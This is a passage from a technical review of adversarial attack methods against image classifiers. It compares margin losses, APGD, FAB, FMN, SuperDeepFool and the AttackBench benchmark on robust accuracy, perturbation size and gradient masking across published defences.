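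Fixing the rival class raised the success rate by about two points on every dataset but multiplied the number of runs. To reduce the number of runs, Gao and colleagues keep only the three wrong classes that score highest on the original image, attack them in order and stop at the first success. On CIFAR-100, attacking three targets achieved 99.49% of the success of attacking all 99 wrong classes in about 3% of the time. On CIFAR-10, attacking three of the nine targets achieved 99.13% of the full success in a third of the time. These figures include only the time saved by limiting the targets, and stopping at the first success saves more time.

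They also tested whether dividing by other scores improves a targeted attack. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the plain difference $z_t - z_c$ succeeded on 5,219 (including images the model already got wrong), and all six rescaled versions did worse. Targeted DLR succeeded on 5,078. The plain difference found 143 errors that DLR missed, and DLR found two that the plain difference missed. The test used one network and a short attack with a fixed step size, so it doesn't rule out an advantage for DLR on defences that distort the loss surface. The result agrees with those on less unusual models, where the denominator brings no benefit.

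The final attack adds APGD's step-size rule. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the version with three targets and 20 steps left a robust accuracy of 46.69%. A longer version with nine targets and 100 steps left 46.12%, the same as AutoAttack with its targeted components. Gao and colleagues estimate that the short version uses about 2% of the computation of this form of AutoAttack. The 3% in their abstract is relative to a version of AutoAttack with untargeted components, which uses less computation.

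Another of their experiments shows a risk of relying on an untargeted margin. They trained one ResNet-18 on adversarial examples from a cross-entropy attack and another on examples from a margin attack, then evaluated both.

| Robust accuracy under | Trained against cross-entropy | Trained against the margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| PGD, margin | 49.95% | 53.26% |
| APGD, DLR | 48.85% | 52.76% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 48.58% | 48.16% |
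| AutoAttack with targeted components | 46.12% | 45.26% |

Training against the margin appeared to improve robustness by more than three points under either of the untargeted score-difference attacks, but robustness under AutoAttack fell by almost one point. The network had learned to resist the kind of attack used in training, and cross-entropy was the strongest of the three untargeted losses against this network by more than four points.

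### When one score dominates

The gradient of the margin is the sum of two parts, one that raises the rival's score and one that lowers the true class's score. If one part is much larger, it determines the gradient's sign at nearly every pixel, and the other has almost no effect. This can still be a good step locally, because the sum is the direction in which the margin rises fastest. It becomes a problem when the steeper score soon levels off, since by then the attack may have reached a point from which it can't usefully change the other score.

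Ma, Jiang and colleagues named this problem in *Imbalanced Gradients* (2023) and proposed an attack called margin decomposition. As Xie and colleagues describe and use it, the attack has two stages. The first stage either only raises the rival class's score or only lowers the true class's, and a further restart would do the other. The second stage starts where the first ended and follows the full margin. Xie and colleagues gave the first stage 25 of the 100 steps and ran the attack once.

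Across the 29 models tested, robust accuracy averaged about 1.3 points lower under margin decomposition than under PGD with the same margin loss and number of steps. Margin decomposition also changes the step size during each stage, so the gain can't be credited entirely to separating the two scores.

A related attack by Antoniou and colleagues alternates between objectives during the run. In the same tests, it did better than margin decomposition on 8 of the 11 ImageNet models, mostly by less than half a point. The improved untargeted APGD from 2026 also uses losses in sequence, starting with cross-entropy. All these attacks explore with one objective before settling on another, and the gains don't seem to depend on a particular pair of objectives.

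### A margin between probabilities

Xie and colleagues' own proposal combines losses in a single formula. Their probability margin loss is the highest wrong-class probability minus the true class's probability, $p_l - p_c$. With $g = p_c - p_l$, its gradient can be written in terms of score differences:

$$\nabla(p_l - p_c) = p_l(1+g)\,\nabla(z_l - z_c) + g\sum_{i \ne l,c} p_i\,\nabla(z_i - z_c).$$

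Like cross-entropy, it includes every wrong class, but it gives the runner-up extra weight. When the classifier is confident, $g$ is near 1 and the runner-up's weight relative to the other wrong classes is about twice what it is in cross-entropy. As the image approaches the boundary, $g$ falls to zero, the other wrong classes stop contributing, and the gradient direction becomes that of the plain margin. In the running example, the gradient is about $(0.46, 0.35)$, which points between the cross-entropy gradient of $(0.51, 0.24)$ and the margin direction $(1,1)$.

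In both PGD and APGD, this loss gave the lowest robust accuracy on all 29 models, by 0.03 to 1.56 points. The gain was largest on ImageNet, where it averaged 1.22 points over the best other loss with APGD. This fits the idea that including more classes helps when there are many of them.

However, every weight in the formula contains a wrong class's probability, so the gradient rounds to zero when the classifier is very confident, as it does with cross-entropy. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison, the targeted form of this objective failed about half the time. The leaderboard models don't test this weakness well, because their developers trained them adversarially and strong attacks had already confirmed much of their robustness. The loss works well on such models, but relying on it to test an unfamiliar defence is risky.

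The difference in probabilities also seems to lose its advantage when the attacker fixes the rival class. Gao and colleagues tested it with a fixed rival as one of six rescaled versions, and it succeeded on 47 fewer images than the plain difference in scores. An attacker who does a separate run for each rival has less need to include the other classes in every step.

Xie and colleagues built the Probability Margin Attack by using their loss in the two-stage procedure of margin decomposition. In the algorithm as printed, a single 100-step run spends its first 25 steps lowering $p_c$. The gradient of $-p_c$ is $p_c$ times the cross-entropy gradient, so in an $l_\infty$ attack these are cross-entropy steps. The remaining 75 steps use the probability margin. Splitting the 100 steps among two or five restarts made the attack slightly weaker.

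The two-stage search already provides much of the benefit of the new loss. Replacing the score margin with the probability margin lowered robust accuracy by about 0.75 points on average in ordinary PGD, but by only 0.17 points in the two-stage attack. The finished attack's robust accuracy was within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's on every model. In a timing test on one ImageNet model, it took 718 seconds, compared with 22,328 seconds for AutoAttack.

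Xie and colleagues then added other attacks to theirs, one at a time, on the ten CIFAR-10 models. Adding PGD or APGD with cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.03 points. Adding targeted APGD lowered it by 0.05 to 0.52 points, and the result was almost the same whether it followed DLR or the plain score difference.

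## When does FAB withstand gradient masking, and when does it fail?

Croce and Hein describe FAB as robust to gradient masking, in which gradients fail to lead an attack to nearby adversarial examples. FAB does withstand masking caused by the scale of the scores, and it also does far better than PGD on some models where the cause is less clear. But FAB relies on gradients too, and on several defences it misses most of the errors that another attack finds.

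### Why rescaling doesn't change the result

Suppose a second classifier has the scores $h_k(x) = a\,z_k(x) + b$, with the same constants $a > 0$ and $b$ for every class. It makes the same predictions as the original classifier, so it has the same adversarial examples. Croce and Hein prove that FAB also returns the same output for both.

The constant $b$ cancels in every score difference, and $a$ multiplies both the difference and its gradient:

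$$h_l - h_c = a\,(z_l - z_c), \qquad \nabla(h_l - h_c) = a\,\nabla(z_l - z_c).$$

With $s_l$ for the score difference and $w_l$ for its gradient, as before, the estimated distance to each boundary stays the same,

$$\frac{|a\,s_l|}{\|a\,w_l\|_q} = \frac{|s_l|}{\|w_l\|_q},$$

so FAB chooses the same class. The hyperplane also stays where it was, because $a\,s_l + \langle a\,w_l,\, x' - x^{(k)} \rangle = 0$ has the same solutions with or without $a$. If the hyperplane misses the box, FAB picks a corner using only the signs of the score difference and the gradient entries, and a positive factor doesn't change a sign.

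The two projections, the weight $\alpha$ and the overshoot depend only on the hyperplane, the box, the original image and the current point. Both classifiers predict the same class at the new point, so FAB steps back in both runs or in neither. Two runs that start from the same point therefore visit the same points, provided any restarts use the same random numbers. The final search divides one score difference by a combination of two, so $a$ cancels there as well, even with the misprinted sign.

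This proof assumes exact arithmetic, and small constants in the code break the invariance at extreme scales. The $10^{-12}$ that Croce adds to each gradient norm rarely matters. The $l_2$ and $l_1$ versions of FAB in AdverTorch and Torchattacks have problems at less extreme scales, because they don't change pixel values whose gradient entries are below $10^{-8}$ in absolute value. For example, if a CIFAR-10 image has a score difference of $-3$ and an estimated $l_\infty$ distance of 0.03, its absolute gradient entries add up to 100, an average of about 0.033 over the 3,072 pixel values. Dividing the scores by ten million lowers the average to $3.3 \times 10^{-9}$, so these versions would leave most pixels unchanged. Evaluators who shrink a model's scores to help PGD should therefore run FAB on the original model.

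The proof also requires $a$ to be the same for every input. If $a$ varies with $x$ but stays positive, the predictions are still the same, but the gradient becomes

$$\nabla(a\,s_l) = a\,\nabla s_l + s_l\,\nabla a.$$

The second term can point away from the boundary. In the two-pixel example, the third class's score difference is $3x_1 - 2$ when both pixels start at 0. Multiplying every score by $e^{2x_1}$ changes no prediction, but it changes the slope of this difference at $x_1 = 0$ from 3 to $-1$. If FAB followed this class, it would try to lower $x_1$, which has to increase to reach the boundary. The DLR loss would not change, because the factor cancels between its numerator and denominator. The example is artificial, but it shows that FAB can get different results on two classifiers with identical predictions.

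### A defence with very large score gaps

Croce and Hein tested the benefit of scale invariance on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 that Pang and colleagues trained without adversarial training. The gaps between this model's class scores are about 200. They ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a budget of 8/255, on both the original model and a copy with its scores divided by a million. They ran FAB only on the original.

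| Attack | Step size | Scores | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| PGD | $\varepsilon/10$ | original | 90.2% |
| PGD | $\varepsilon/2$ | original | 90.2% |
| PGD | $\varepsilon/10$ | divided by $10^6$ | 12.9% |
| PGD | $\varepsilon/2$ | divided by $10^6$ | 2.5% |
| FAB | none | original | 0.3% |

The step size made no difference until the scores were small enough that the cross-entropy gradient no longer rounded to zero. After that, a larger step lowered robust accuracy by another ten points. FAB needed neither smaller scores nor a larger step. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4% robust accuracy using PGD on their own training loss, and had noted that cross-entropy gave a much weaker attack.

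The remaining gap between PGD and FAB may come from the direction of the gradient. Dividing the scores by a million reduces a gap of 200 to 0.0002, so all ten classes have a probability of almost exactly 0.1. The cross-entropy gradient then weights all nine score differences equally, including those for classes that are hard to reach, whereas FAB targets only the class whose boundary seems nearest. Rescaling is also unreliable, as it helped Tramèr and colleagues only a little against this defence.

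The test confirms that FAB withstands this kind of masking, but so does APGD when it follows a score difference.

### An MNIST model attacked in other norms

According to Croce and Hein, Tramèr and Boneh argued in 2019 that training an MNIST model against $l_\infty$ attacks masks its gradients, which makes it seem more robust in $l_1$ and $l_2$ than it is. The results of $l_2$ attacks on Mądry and colleagues' model, run on 500 images, support this. The table shows robust accuracy at five budgets.

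| Attack | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Carlini–Wagner | 88.8% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 53.8% | 46.8% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 89.8% | 77.0% | 57.8% | 36.4% | 13.4% |
| FAB, one start | 84.2% | 47.0% | 15.6% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| FAB, 100 starts | 65.4% | 12.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a budget of 2, PGD left a robust accuracy of 57.8%, while FAB found errors for nearly all of the images. Even a single run of FAB did much better than 100 runs of PGD. The difference is as large in $l_1$, where PGD left a robust accuracy of 58.7% at a budget of 12.5 and FAB left 0.5%.

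Croce and Hein argue that FAB withstands gradient masking because it depends on the gradient's direction and not on its length. This can't be the whole reason, because their $l_2$ version of PGD also divides the gradient by its length. Following a score difference isn't enough either, since the Carlini–Wagner attack follows one and did worse than PGD at a budget of 2. FAB may benefit from not having to stay within a budget. It can cross the boundary far from the original image and then move closer, while PGD uses gradients only from inside the allowed region. No experiment in the paper tests this separately from FAB's other features.

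PGD was also weak on a CIFAR-10 model trained against $l_\infty$ attacks. As the $l_1$ budget grew from 12.5 to 20, the model's robust accuracy fell only from 33.9% to 32.8% under PGD, but from 8.7% to 1.3% under FAB. At an $l_2$ budget of 1.25, robust accuracy was 33.2% under PGD, 11.2% under FAB and 12.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack is older than FAB and also uses a score difference, and it did almost as well, so PGD's cross-entropy loss is more likely to explain its poor results here than on MNIST.

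The MNIST model accounts for much of FAB's average advantage over PGD. Across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, average robust accuracy in $l_2$ was 9.4 points lower under FAB than under PGD. Without this model, the difference was 3.4 points.

### Defences that distort the loss surface

Croce and Hein say that FAB is less affected than PGD by the five CIFAR-10 defences that seem to distort the loss surface. Their results at a budget of 8/255 support this for the untargeted attacks.

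| Model | APGD, DLR | FAB | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zhang and Wang | 48.96% | 40.84% | 37.29% | 38.48% |
| Zhang and Xu | 49.40% | 40.36% | 37.54% | 38.99% |
| Kim and Wang | 48.41% | 38.88% | 35.93% | 35.41% |
| Wang and Zhang (stronger model) | 40.33% | 33.51% | 33.61% | 31.19% |
| Wang and Zhang (weaker model) | 36.58% | 31.82% | 29.73% | 29.10% |

Untargeted FAB beat untargeted APGD by 4.8 to 9.5 points. When both attacks tried each wrong class in turn, FAB was slightly better on three models and slightly worse on two. Most of untargeted FAB's advantage therefore seems to come from choosing a better class to target.

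### Missed errors on MNIST in $l_\infty$

One of FAB's weaker results was in $l_\infty$, on the same MNIST model where it did so well in $l_2$. With 100 starts each, FAB and PGD were close at the training budget of 0.3, but FAB fell behind at larger budgets. At 0.325 it left a robust accuracy of 81.3%, compared with 64.7% for PGD, and at 0.35 it left 23.8%, against PGD's 13.8%.

Croce and Hein don't explain this, but robust accuracy falls so steeply here that small errors in distance change it a lot. PGD's robust accuracy drops from 87.6% at a budget of 0.3 to 13.8% at 0.35. If we interpolate between the measured budgets, PGD would reach 81.3% at about 0.307 and 23.8% at about 0.345. FAB needed budgets about 6% and 1.4% larger to reach the same accuracies. Its perturbations were therefore only slightly too large, but that was enough for many more images to be counted as robust.

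FAB shows a similar weakness on other MNIST models. Croce and Hein compared the four attacks in AutoAttack on nine models at a budget of 0.3, and targeted FAB was the weakest on seven. Square Attack was the strongest on eight and tied for first on the ninth. Because Square Attack doesn't use gradients, its success suggests that some gradient masking remains even when an attack follows score differences.

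One of these models, by Zhang and colleagues, comes with a proof that at least 93.32% of the test images have no adversarial example within the budget. AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 93.96%, so it found an adversarial example for nearly every image that could have one. Targeted FAB reduced accuracy only to 96.84%. Of the 442 correctly classified images for which AutoAttack found an adversarial example, FAB found one for at most 154.

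### Discontinuous scores

FAB's most complete failure was on the defence by Xiao and colleagues, known as k-winners-take-all, whose class scores jump between nearby images.

The model that Croce and Hein tested classifies 79.28% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. At a budget of 0.031, both versions of FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, so they failed on all 7,928 correctly classified images. APGD lowered accuracy to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. With twice as many queries and ten restarts, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images.

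Croce and Hein attribute APGD's difficulty to the discontinuous scores but don't separately explain FAB's. Tramèr and colleagues show the problem FAB would face, using a different network with the same defence. They plotted the gap between the true class's score and the next highest along a random direction. As the input changed by at most 0.1%, the gap stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new value and stayed roughly constant again. The gradient describes only the current flat section, not the next jump.

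FAB uses that gradient to estimate where the score difference reaches zero, which may be many jumps away. Its hyperplane is then a poor approximation of the real boundary. PGD's direction is just as uninformative, but PGD stays within the budget and tests a new point at every step. Tramèr and colleagues found that PGD seemed to hit adversarial examples by chance. FAB can take its steps outside the budget, where a misclassification doesn't count. That may explain why FAB did worse than APGD, but its failure on every image is surprising, and a numerical fault could also have contributed.

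FAB might do better with a smoother gradient, which it could get by averaging the gradients of score differences over many random perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues broke this defence by averaging the cross-entropy gradient in this way. The published version of FAB uses the gradient at a single point.

### A failure without a known cause

FAB failed almost as badly against Chan and colleagues' defence. At 8/255, targeted FAB left their CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 58.13%, compared with 0.53% for APGD on targeted DLR. Square Attack did even worse than FAB, at 71.43%. Croce and Hein give no reason for FAB's failure.

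Other results rule out the simplest explanations. PGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to about 1.9%, so the gradients were useful and the loss wasn't saturated. PGD on the plain margin reduced it to about 1.3%, so score differences were a good objective too. The problem must lie in how FAB used those differences.

PGD did worse with large steps. With cross-entropy, steps of $\varepsilon/10$ or $\varepsilon/4$ left 1.89%, while steps of $2\varepsilon$ left 9.67%. The largest step also did worse with the margin. The gradient may therefore be reliable over short distances but not over the longer distance to the boundary, where FAB needs it. This would only partly explain FAB's weakness, because even the worst of these PGD runs was far stronger than FAB.

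### Randomised defences

FAB returns points on or just past the decision boundary, so a randomised classifier may still classify them correctly. Croce and Hein therefore left FAB out of their tests on two randomised defences, but they included it in their tests on three versions of JEM, a partly random classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues. The results are for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, averaged over five evaluations of the same adversarial examples.

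| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| JEM-0 | 92.82% | 7.19% | 12.63% | 66.48% | 73.12% |
| JEM-1 | 92.31% | 9.15% | 13.85% | 62.71% | 79.25% |
| JEM-10 | 90.99% | 11.69% | 15.88% | 63.07% | 79.32% |

These results are less clear evidence that FAB is unsuitable for randomised defences than Croce and Hein take them to be. They created all the adversarial examples on JEM-0, because its random component has little influence, and reused them on the other two. If randomness were the main problem, FAB should have done best on JEM-0, but it did worst there.

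Even a little randomness could still change how a model classifies points so close to the boundary. Suppose JEM-0 classified each of FAB's adversarial examples correctly half the time. FAB would then have found examples for about 53% of the test images, and its robust accuracy would vary between evaluations with a standard deviation of about 0.36 points. The measured standard deviation was 0.34 points, compared with 0.06 for APGD on cross-entropy. On JEM-1 and JEM-10, however, FAB's measured standard deviation was only about half the value that the same calculation gives, and five evaluations provide only a rough estimate.

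Under this assumption, FAB would also have missed many errors before randomness had any effect, since APGD on cross-entropy fooled JEM-0 on about 86% of the images, well above 53%. Randomness could explain more of the gap if it restored the correct answer more than half the time. Croce and Hein could have tested this by moving FAB's examples slightly further past the boundary before evaluating them.

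### How large the worst failures are

The claim that FAB is robust to gradient masking is therefore too broad. FAB withstands masking caused by multiplying the scores by a constant, and small gradients do no harm if the score differences shrink in proportion. It has no general protection against gradients that point in an unhelpful direction or that describe the scores only in a tiny region around the image.

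Croce and Hein measured reliability by how far each attack fell behind the best of the four in AutoAttack. Across 49 models without randomness, the largest gap they report is less than 12 points for APGD on targeted DLR, 59 for targeted FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD on cross-entropy. The Square Attack figure omits a model from another paper by Pang and colleagues, on which Square Attack left 88.55% accuracy and targeted APGD left 0.01%. The table uses the corrected value and adds the number of models on which each attack was more than ten points behind the best.

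| Attack | Worst gap (percentage points) | Models more than 10 points behind |
|---|---:|---:|
| APGD, targeted DLR | 11.9 | 1 |
| Targeted FAB | 58.8 | 2 |
| Square Attack | 88.5 | at least 21 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 89.5 | 10 |

FAB rarely failed badly. It fell more than ten points behind only on the defences by Xiao and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues. On the other 47 models, it was never more than 6.8 points behind, and the larger of these gaps were all on MNIST. Attacks on the cross-entropy loss failed much more often, mostly on defences where attacks on a score difference still worked.

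These gaps can understate a failure, because they compare each attack only with the other three. FAB and targeted DLR both have their worst gap on the k-winners-take-all model, where the comparison is with Square Attack's standard result of 20.44%. The longer run of Square Attack gave 8.0%, though on only 500 images. The gap from that result is about 24 points for targeted DLR and 71 for FAB.

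## Do newer minimum-norm attacks find smaller perturbations than FAB?

Two newer attacks, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) and SuperDeepFool, found smaller perturbations than FAB in their developers' own tests. Results were more mixed in a later benchmark that gave every attack the same amount of computation. FMN was better than FAB in $l_1$, roughly level in $l_2$ and slightly behind in $l_\infty$, except on one defence where FAB failed almost completely.

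### How FMN works

FMN comes from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. It follows the logit margin $m$ and keeps the perturbation $\delta$ inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original image, much as PGD does. Unlike PGD, it changes the radius as it goes. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Compute the margin $m$ and its gradient $g$ at the current point.
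2. Update the radius. If the point is misclassified, multiply $\varepsilon$ by $1-\gamma$, or use the smallest successful distance so far if that is lower. If the point is correctly classified but FMN has found an error before, multiply $\varepsilon$ by $1+\gamma$.
3. Move $\delta$ by $-\alpha\, g/\|g\|_2$, project it back into the ball and clip the image to the box.

With $\gamma = 0.05$, a radius of 0.70 shrinks to 0.665 after a point succeeds and grows back to about 0.698 if the next one fails. Both $\gamma$ and the step size $\alpha$ decrease along a cosine curve, so the radius swings less and less around the distance to the boundary.

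Before the first success, FMN sets the radius from a linear approximation:

$$\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_p + \frac{m}{\|g\|_q}.$$

The fraction is the distance FAB would estimate for the runner-up class. FAB moves the image to that estimated boundary, whereas FMN uses the estimate only to limit how far the image may move. If the estimate is much too large, the limit is loose, but FMN still takes a step of size $\alpha$.

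An FMN iteration needs one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of classes. But FMN has step sizes to tune, and it moves toward the runner-up class even when another class's boundary is closer. In the three-class example, it would settle near the runner-up's boundary at an $l_2$ distance of 0.71, while FAB finds the third class's boundary at 0.67. Multiplying the scores by a constant affects neither attack, because FMN also divides by the length of the gradient.

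### FMN's first comparison with FAB

The FMN paper compares the attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, using four MNIST models and three CIFAR-10 models. Each attack ran 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points, and the best result counted. The table shows the median distance after 1,000 forward passes.

| Model | $l_1$: FAB | FMN | $l_2$: FAB | FMN | $l_\infty$: FAB | FMN |
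|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, no defence | 6.60 | 5.57 | 1.45 | 1.41 | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 3.08 | 2.95 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 0.337 | 0.339 |
| MNIST, Rony and colleagues | 14.23 | 12.04 | 2.62 | 2.50 | 0.233 | 0.226 |
| MNIST, Zhang and colleagues | 109.4 | 1.96 | 2.97 | 0.94 | 0.421 | 0.404 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 4.79 | 3.04 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
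| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 5.17 | 3.43 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| CIFAR-10, Rony and colleagues | 8.79 | 8.26 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.025 | 0.024 |

FMN had the smaller median in 20 of the 21 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, its advantage was 3% to 8% in $l_2$ and $l_\infty$, and more than 30% in $l_1$ on two of the three models.

The gap widened when each attack had to use one setting for all images. In $l_1$ on the MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues, FAB's median distance rose from 3.08 to 225.7, while FMN's rose only to 4.18. A distance of 225.7 is an average change of 0.29 per pixel. FAB's fallback of jumping to a corner of the box could produce changes that large, or the code may have malfunctioned. The experiment used the AdverTorch version of FAB, whose batch error seems too small to explain the result.

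A failed attack counted as an infinite distance, so these medians show only that FAB succeeded on at least half of the images. The paper doesn't report FAB's failure rates.

The speed results also need some care, because each attack was measured against its own final median perturbation. An attack that ended with a large perturbation could therefore still look fast. In $l_\infty$, FMN came within 10% of its final median after 5 to 22 forward passes, and FAB after 11 to 54. In $l_2$, FAB was quicker on three of the seven models. Counting forward passes also leaves out most of the computation in untargeted FAB, which is in its backward passes. On CIFAR-10, FAB took 84 to 110 milliseconds per forward pass, compared with 25 to 31 for FMN. The comparison did not include targeted FAB.

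### SuperDeepFool's return to DeepFool

*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) returns to DeepFool, the simpler attack that inspired FAB. It starts from the fact that, ignoring the box constraint, the smallest $l_2$ perturbation must meet the decision boundary at a right angle. DeepFool's perturbations often don't. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the boundary's perpendicular averaged only 0.14, where 1 would be ideal.

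SuperDeepFool first runs DeepFool until it reaches a misclassified point $\tilde{x}$. It then computes the gradient $w$ of the score difference between the new class and the true class at $\tilde{x}$, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along $w$:

$$x \leftarrow x_0 + \frac{\langle \tilde{x} - x_0,\, w\rangle}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w,$$

where $x_0$ is the original image. If the classifier gets the new point right, DeepFool starts again from there. Otherwise the loop ends, and a line search moves the point back towards the boundary. On the ResNet-18, this raised the average cosine to 0.72.

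The projection closely resembles FAB's pull towards the original. If $\tilde{x}$ lies on the boundary and the box doesn't interfere, the new point is the projection $P(x_0)$ that FAB also computes. FAB gives this point a weight of at most 0.1, while SuperDeepFool moves all the way to it. Suppose the original image is at $(0,0)$, DeepFool stops at $(0.70, 0.15)$ and the gradient there is $(3,0)$. SuperDeepFool removes the useless change to the second pixel in one step. FAB would remove it gradually, which is safer if the boundary curves but takes more iterations.

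The next table gives median $l_2$ distances and the average number of gradients per image, as Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report them.

| Model | FAB distance | SuperDeepFool distance | FAB gradients | SuperDeepFool gradients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, Zhang and colleagues | 3.34 | 1.37 | 10,000 | 52 |
| CIFAR-10, normally trained | 0.11 | 0.09 | 100 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.77 | 0.65 | 210 | 46 |
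| ImageNet, normally trained | 0.10 | 0.09 | 900 | 37 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 0.81 | 0.80 | 900 | 49 |

SuperDeepFool found smaller perturbations than FAB on all five models, though the ImageNet differences are tiny. Its savings in computation are less certain because the gradient counts for FAB are inconsistent. On MNIST, 1,000 iterations count as 10,000 gradients, one for each class at each iteration. On the normally trained CIFAR-10 model, FAB ran for at least 100 iterations but is counted as using only 100 gradients. The ImageNet count of 900 would match nine targeted runs of 100 iterations each.

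Some of SuperDeepFool's advantage comes from the line search. In another test on four CIFAR-10 models, its medians were below FAB's on all four with the line search, but on only two without it. Adding a line search to FAB changed none of its medians to two decimal places. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues attribute this to FAB's existing final search. The PyTorch versions of FAB omit that search, so if the test used one of those versions, the result suggests that FAB has little to gain from a line search.

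Their results for FMN conflict with its first evaluation. On a CIFAR-10 model by Rony and colleagues, they report a median distance of 0.75 for FAB and either 1.10 or 1.43 for FMN, depending on the experiment. In the FMN paper, FMN does slightly better than FAB on a model by the same group. On the MNIST model in the table, FMN's median distance (1.34) was much smaller than FAB's, but FMN failed on 11% of images and FAB on only 0.02%. The settings seem to affect the results at least as much as the choice of attack does.

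### What tuning FMN reveals about the loss

In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) searched over FMN's settings. Their version of FMN can use the logit margin, the cross-entropy loss or the DLR loss. It can update the perturbation in four ways: plain gradient descent with either of two step-size schedules, or the optimisers Adam and AdaMax, which adapt their own steps. Each loss can be paired with each update method, giving 12 combinations.

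In $l_\infty$, they ran 32 trials with different settings for each combination on each of nine CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet models. They used a statistical model of the earlier results to choose most of the settings, aiming to minimise the median distance. They then tested the best combinations on separate images.

DLR was the most successful loss. Gradient descent with DLR and a cosine schedule ranked in the top three for every CIFAR-10 model and first for six of the nine. But the differences were very small. On one model, the same optimiser and schedule gave a median of 0.051720 with the logit margin and 0.051725 with DLR. On another, cross-entropy gave 0.05196 and DLR gave 0.05176, which is 0.4% smaller.

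Of the results, these two pairs come closest to isolating the effect of the loss, but they don't fully isolate it because each loss had its own tuned settings. The pairs also appear only where both losses reached the top three, so the gap may be larger on the remaining models. Still, they show that cross-entropy can nearly match a score difference on an adversarially trained model when the other settings suit it.

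Mura and colleagues attribute DLR's success to its insensitivity to the scale of the scores, which they say makes the step size easier to tune. That can't be the main reason in $l_\infty$, because their attack takes the sign of the gradient before passing it to the optimiser, and the sign doesn't depend on scale. DLR's extra term for the third class is a more likely cause.

At the usual budgets, the tuned attack lowered robust accuracy more than the better of two untargeted APGD attacks did on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models and all three ImageNet models. Mura and colleagues did not compare it with FAB. Tuning one combination took about 263 seconds with batches of 128 images, so tuning all 12 would take nearly an hour per model.

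### AttackBench: equal computation for every attack

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such differences in set-up. They tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks with default settings and allowed each one a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Their software wraps the model and counts every pass. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can finish without crashing but can't make progress. The wrapper also keeps the closest adversarial example seen during the run, even if the attack returns a worse one. Fixed-budget attacks such as APGD use their passes for a ten-step search for the smallest perturbation budget at which they succeed.

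To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues compare its robust-accuracy curve with that of an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest distance that any implementation found for each image. If $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best attack breaks every image, the score is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_{\text{attack}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_{\text{best}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}.$$

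Here $\rho(0)$ is the accuracy without an attack. Suppose a model classifies two images correctly and the best known distances are 0.02 and 0.04, so $\varepsilon_0 = 0.04$. An attack that finds distances of 0.03 and 0.04 scores $(0.04 - 0.035)/(0.04 - 0.03)$, or 50%. Any distance beyond $\varepsilon_0$ adds nothing to the score, so an attack can change the model's decision on every image and still score close to zero.

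FAB is in neither the top five nor the bottom five in any norm. Its scores differ sharply between models, which its average doesn't show. The percentage scores below are for the CIFAR-10 models, with both attacks run from Adversarial Library, a public collection of attacks.

| Model | $l_1$: FAB | FMN | $l_2$: FAB | FMN | $l_\infty$: FAB | FMN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 83 | 97 | 96.9 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 96.9 |
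| Certified training (Zhang and colleagues) | 74 | 75 | 86.1 | 85.2 | 96.6 | 80.0 |
| Confidence-calibrated training (Stutz and colleagues) | 90 | 94 | 97.4 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 95.1 |
| Adversarial training with extra data (Wang and colleagues) | 88 | 95 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| k-winners-take-all (Xiao and colleagues) | 2 | 91 | 1.2 | 81.2 | 0.6 | 81.1 |

If results were averaged over the first four models, FAB would rank second in $l_2$, behind Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), and third in $l_\infty$, behind the untargeted and targeted versions of APGD. The pass counts imply that FAB ran only about 180 iterations in 2,000 passes, while FMN ran 1,000. Three of FMN's four authors also worked on AttackBench, so a bias towards FAB is unlikely.

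In Croce and Hein's evaluation, neither version of FAB found any errors on the k-winners-take-all model. In AttackBench, FAB eventually found $l_\infty$ errors for nearly every image, but they were so far from the original images that its score was close to zero. DeepFool scored about 1% on this model in $l_2$ and $l_\infty$. FMN and APGD, which take steps of limited size, scored above 80%. This pattern supports the idea that FAB fails on this model because it relies on a linear estimate over too long a distance.

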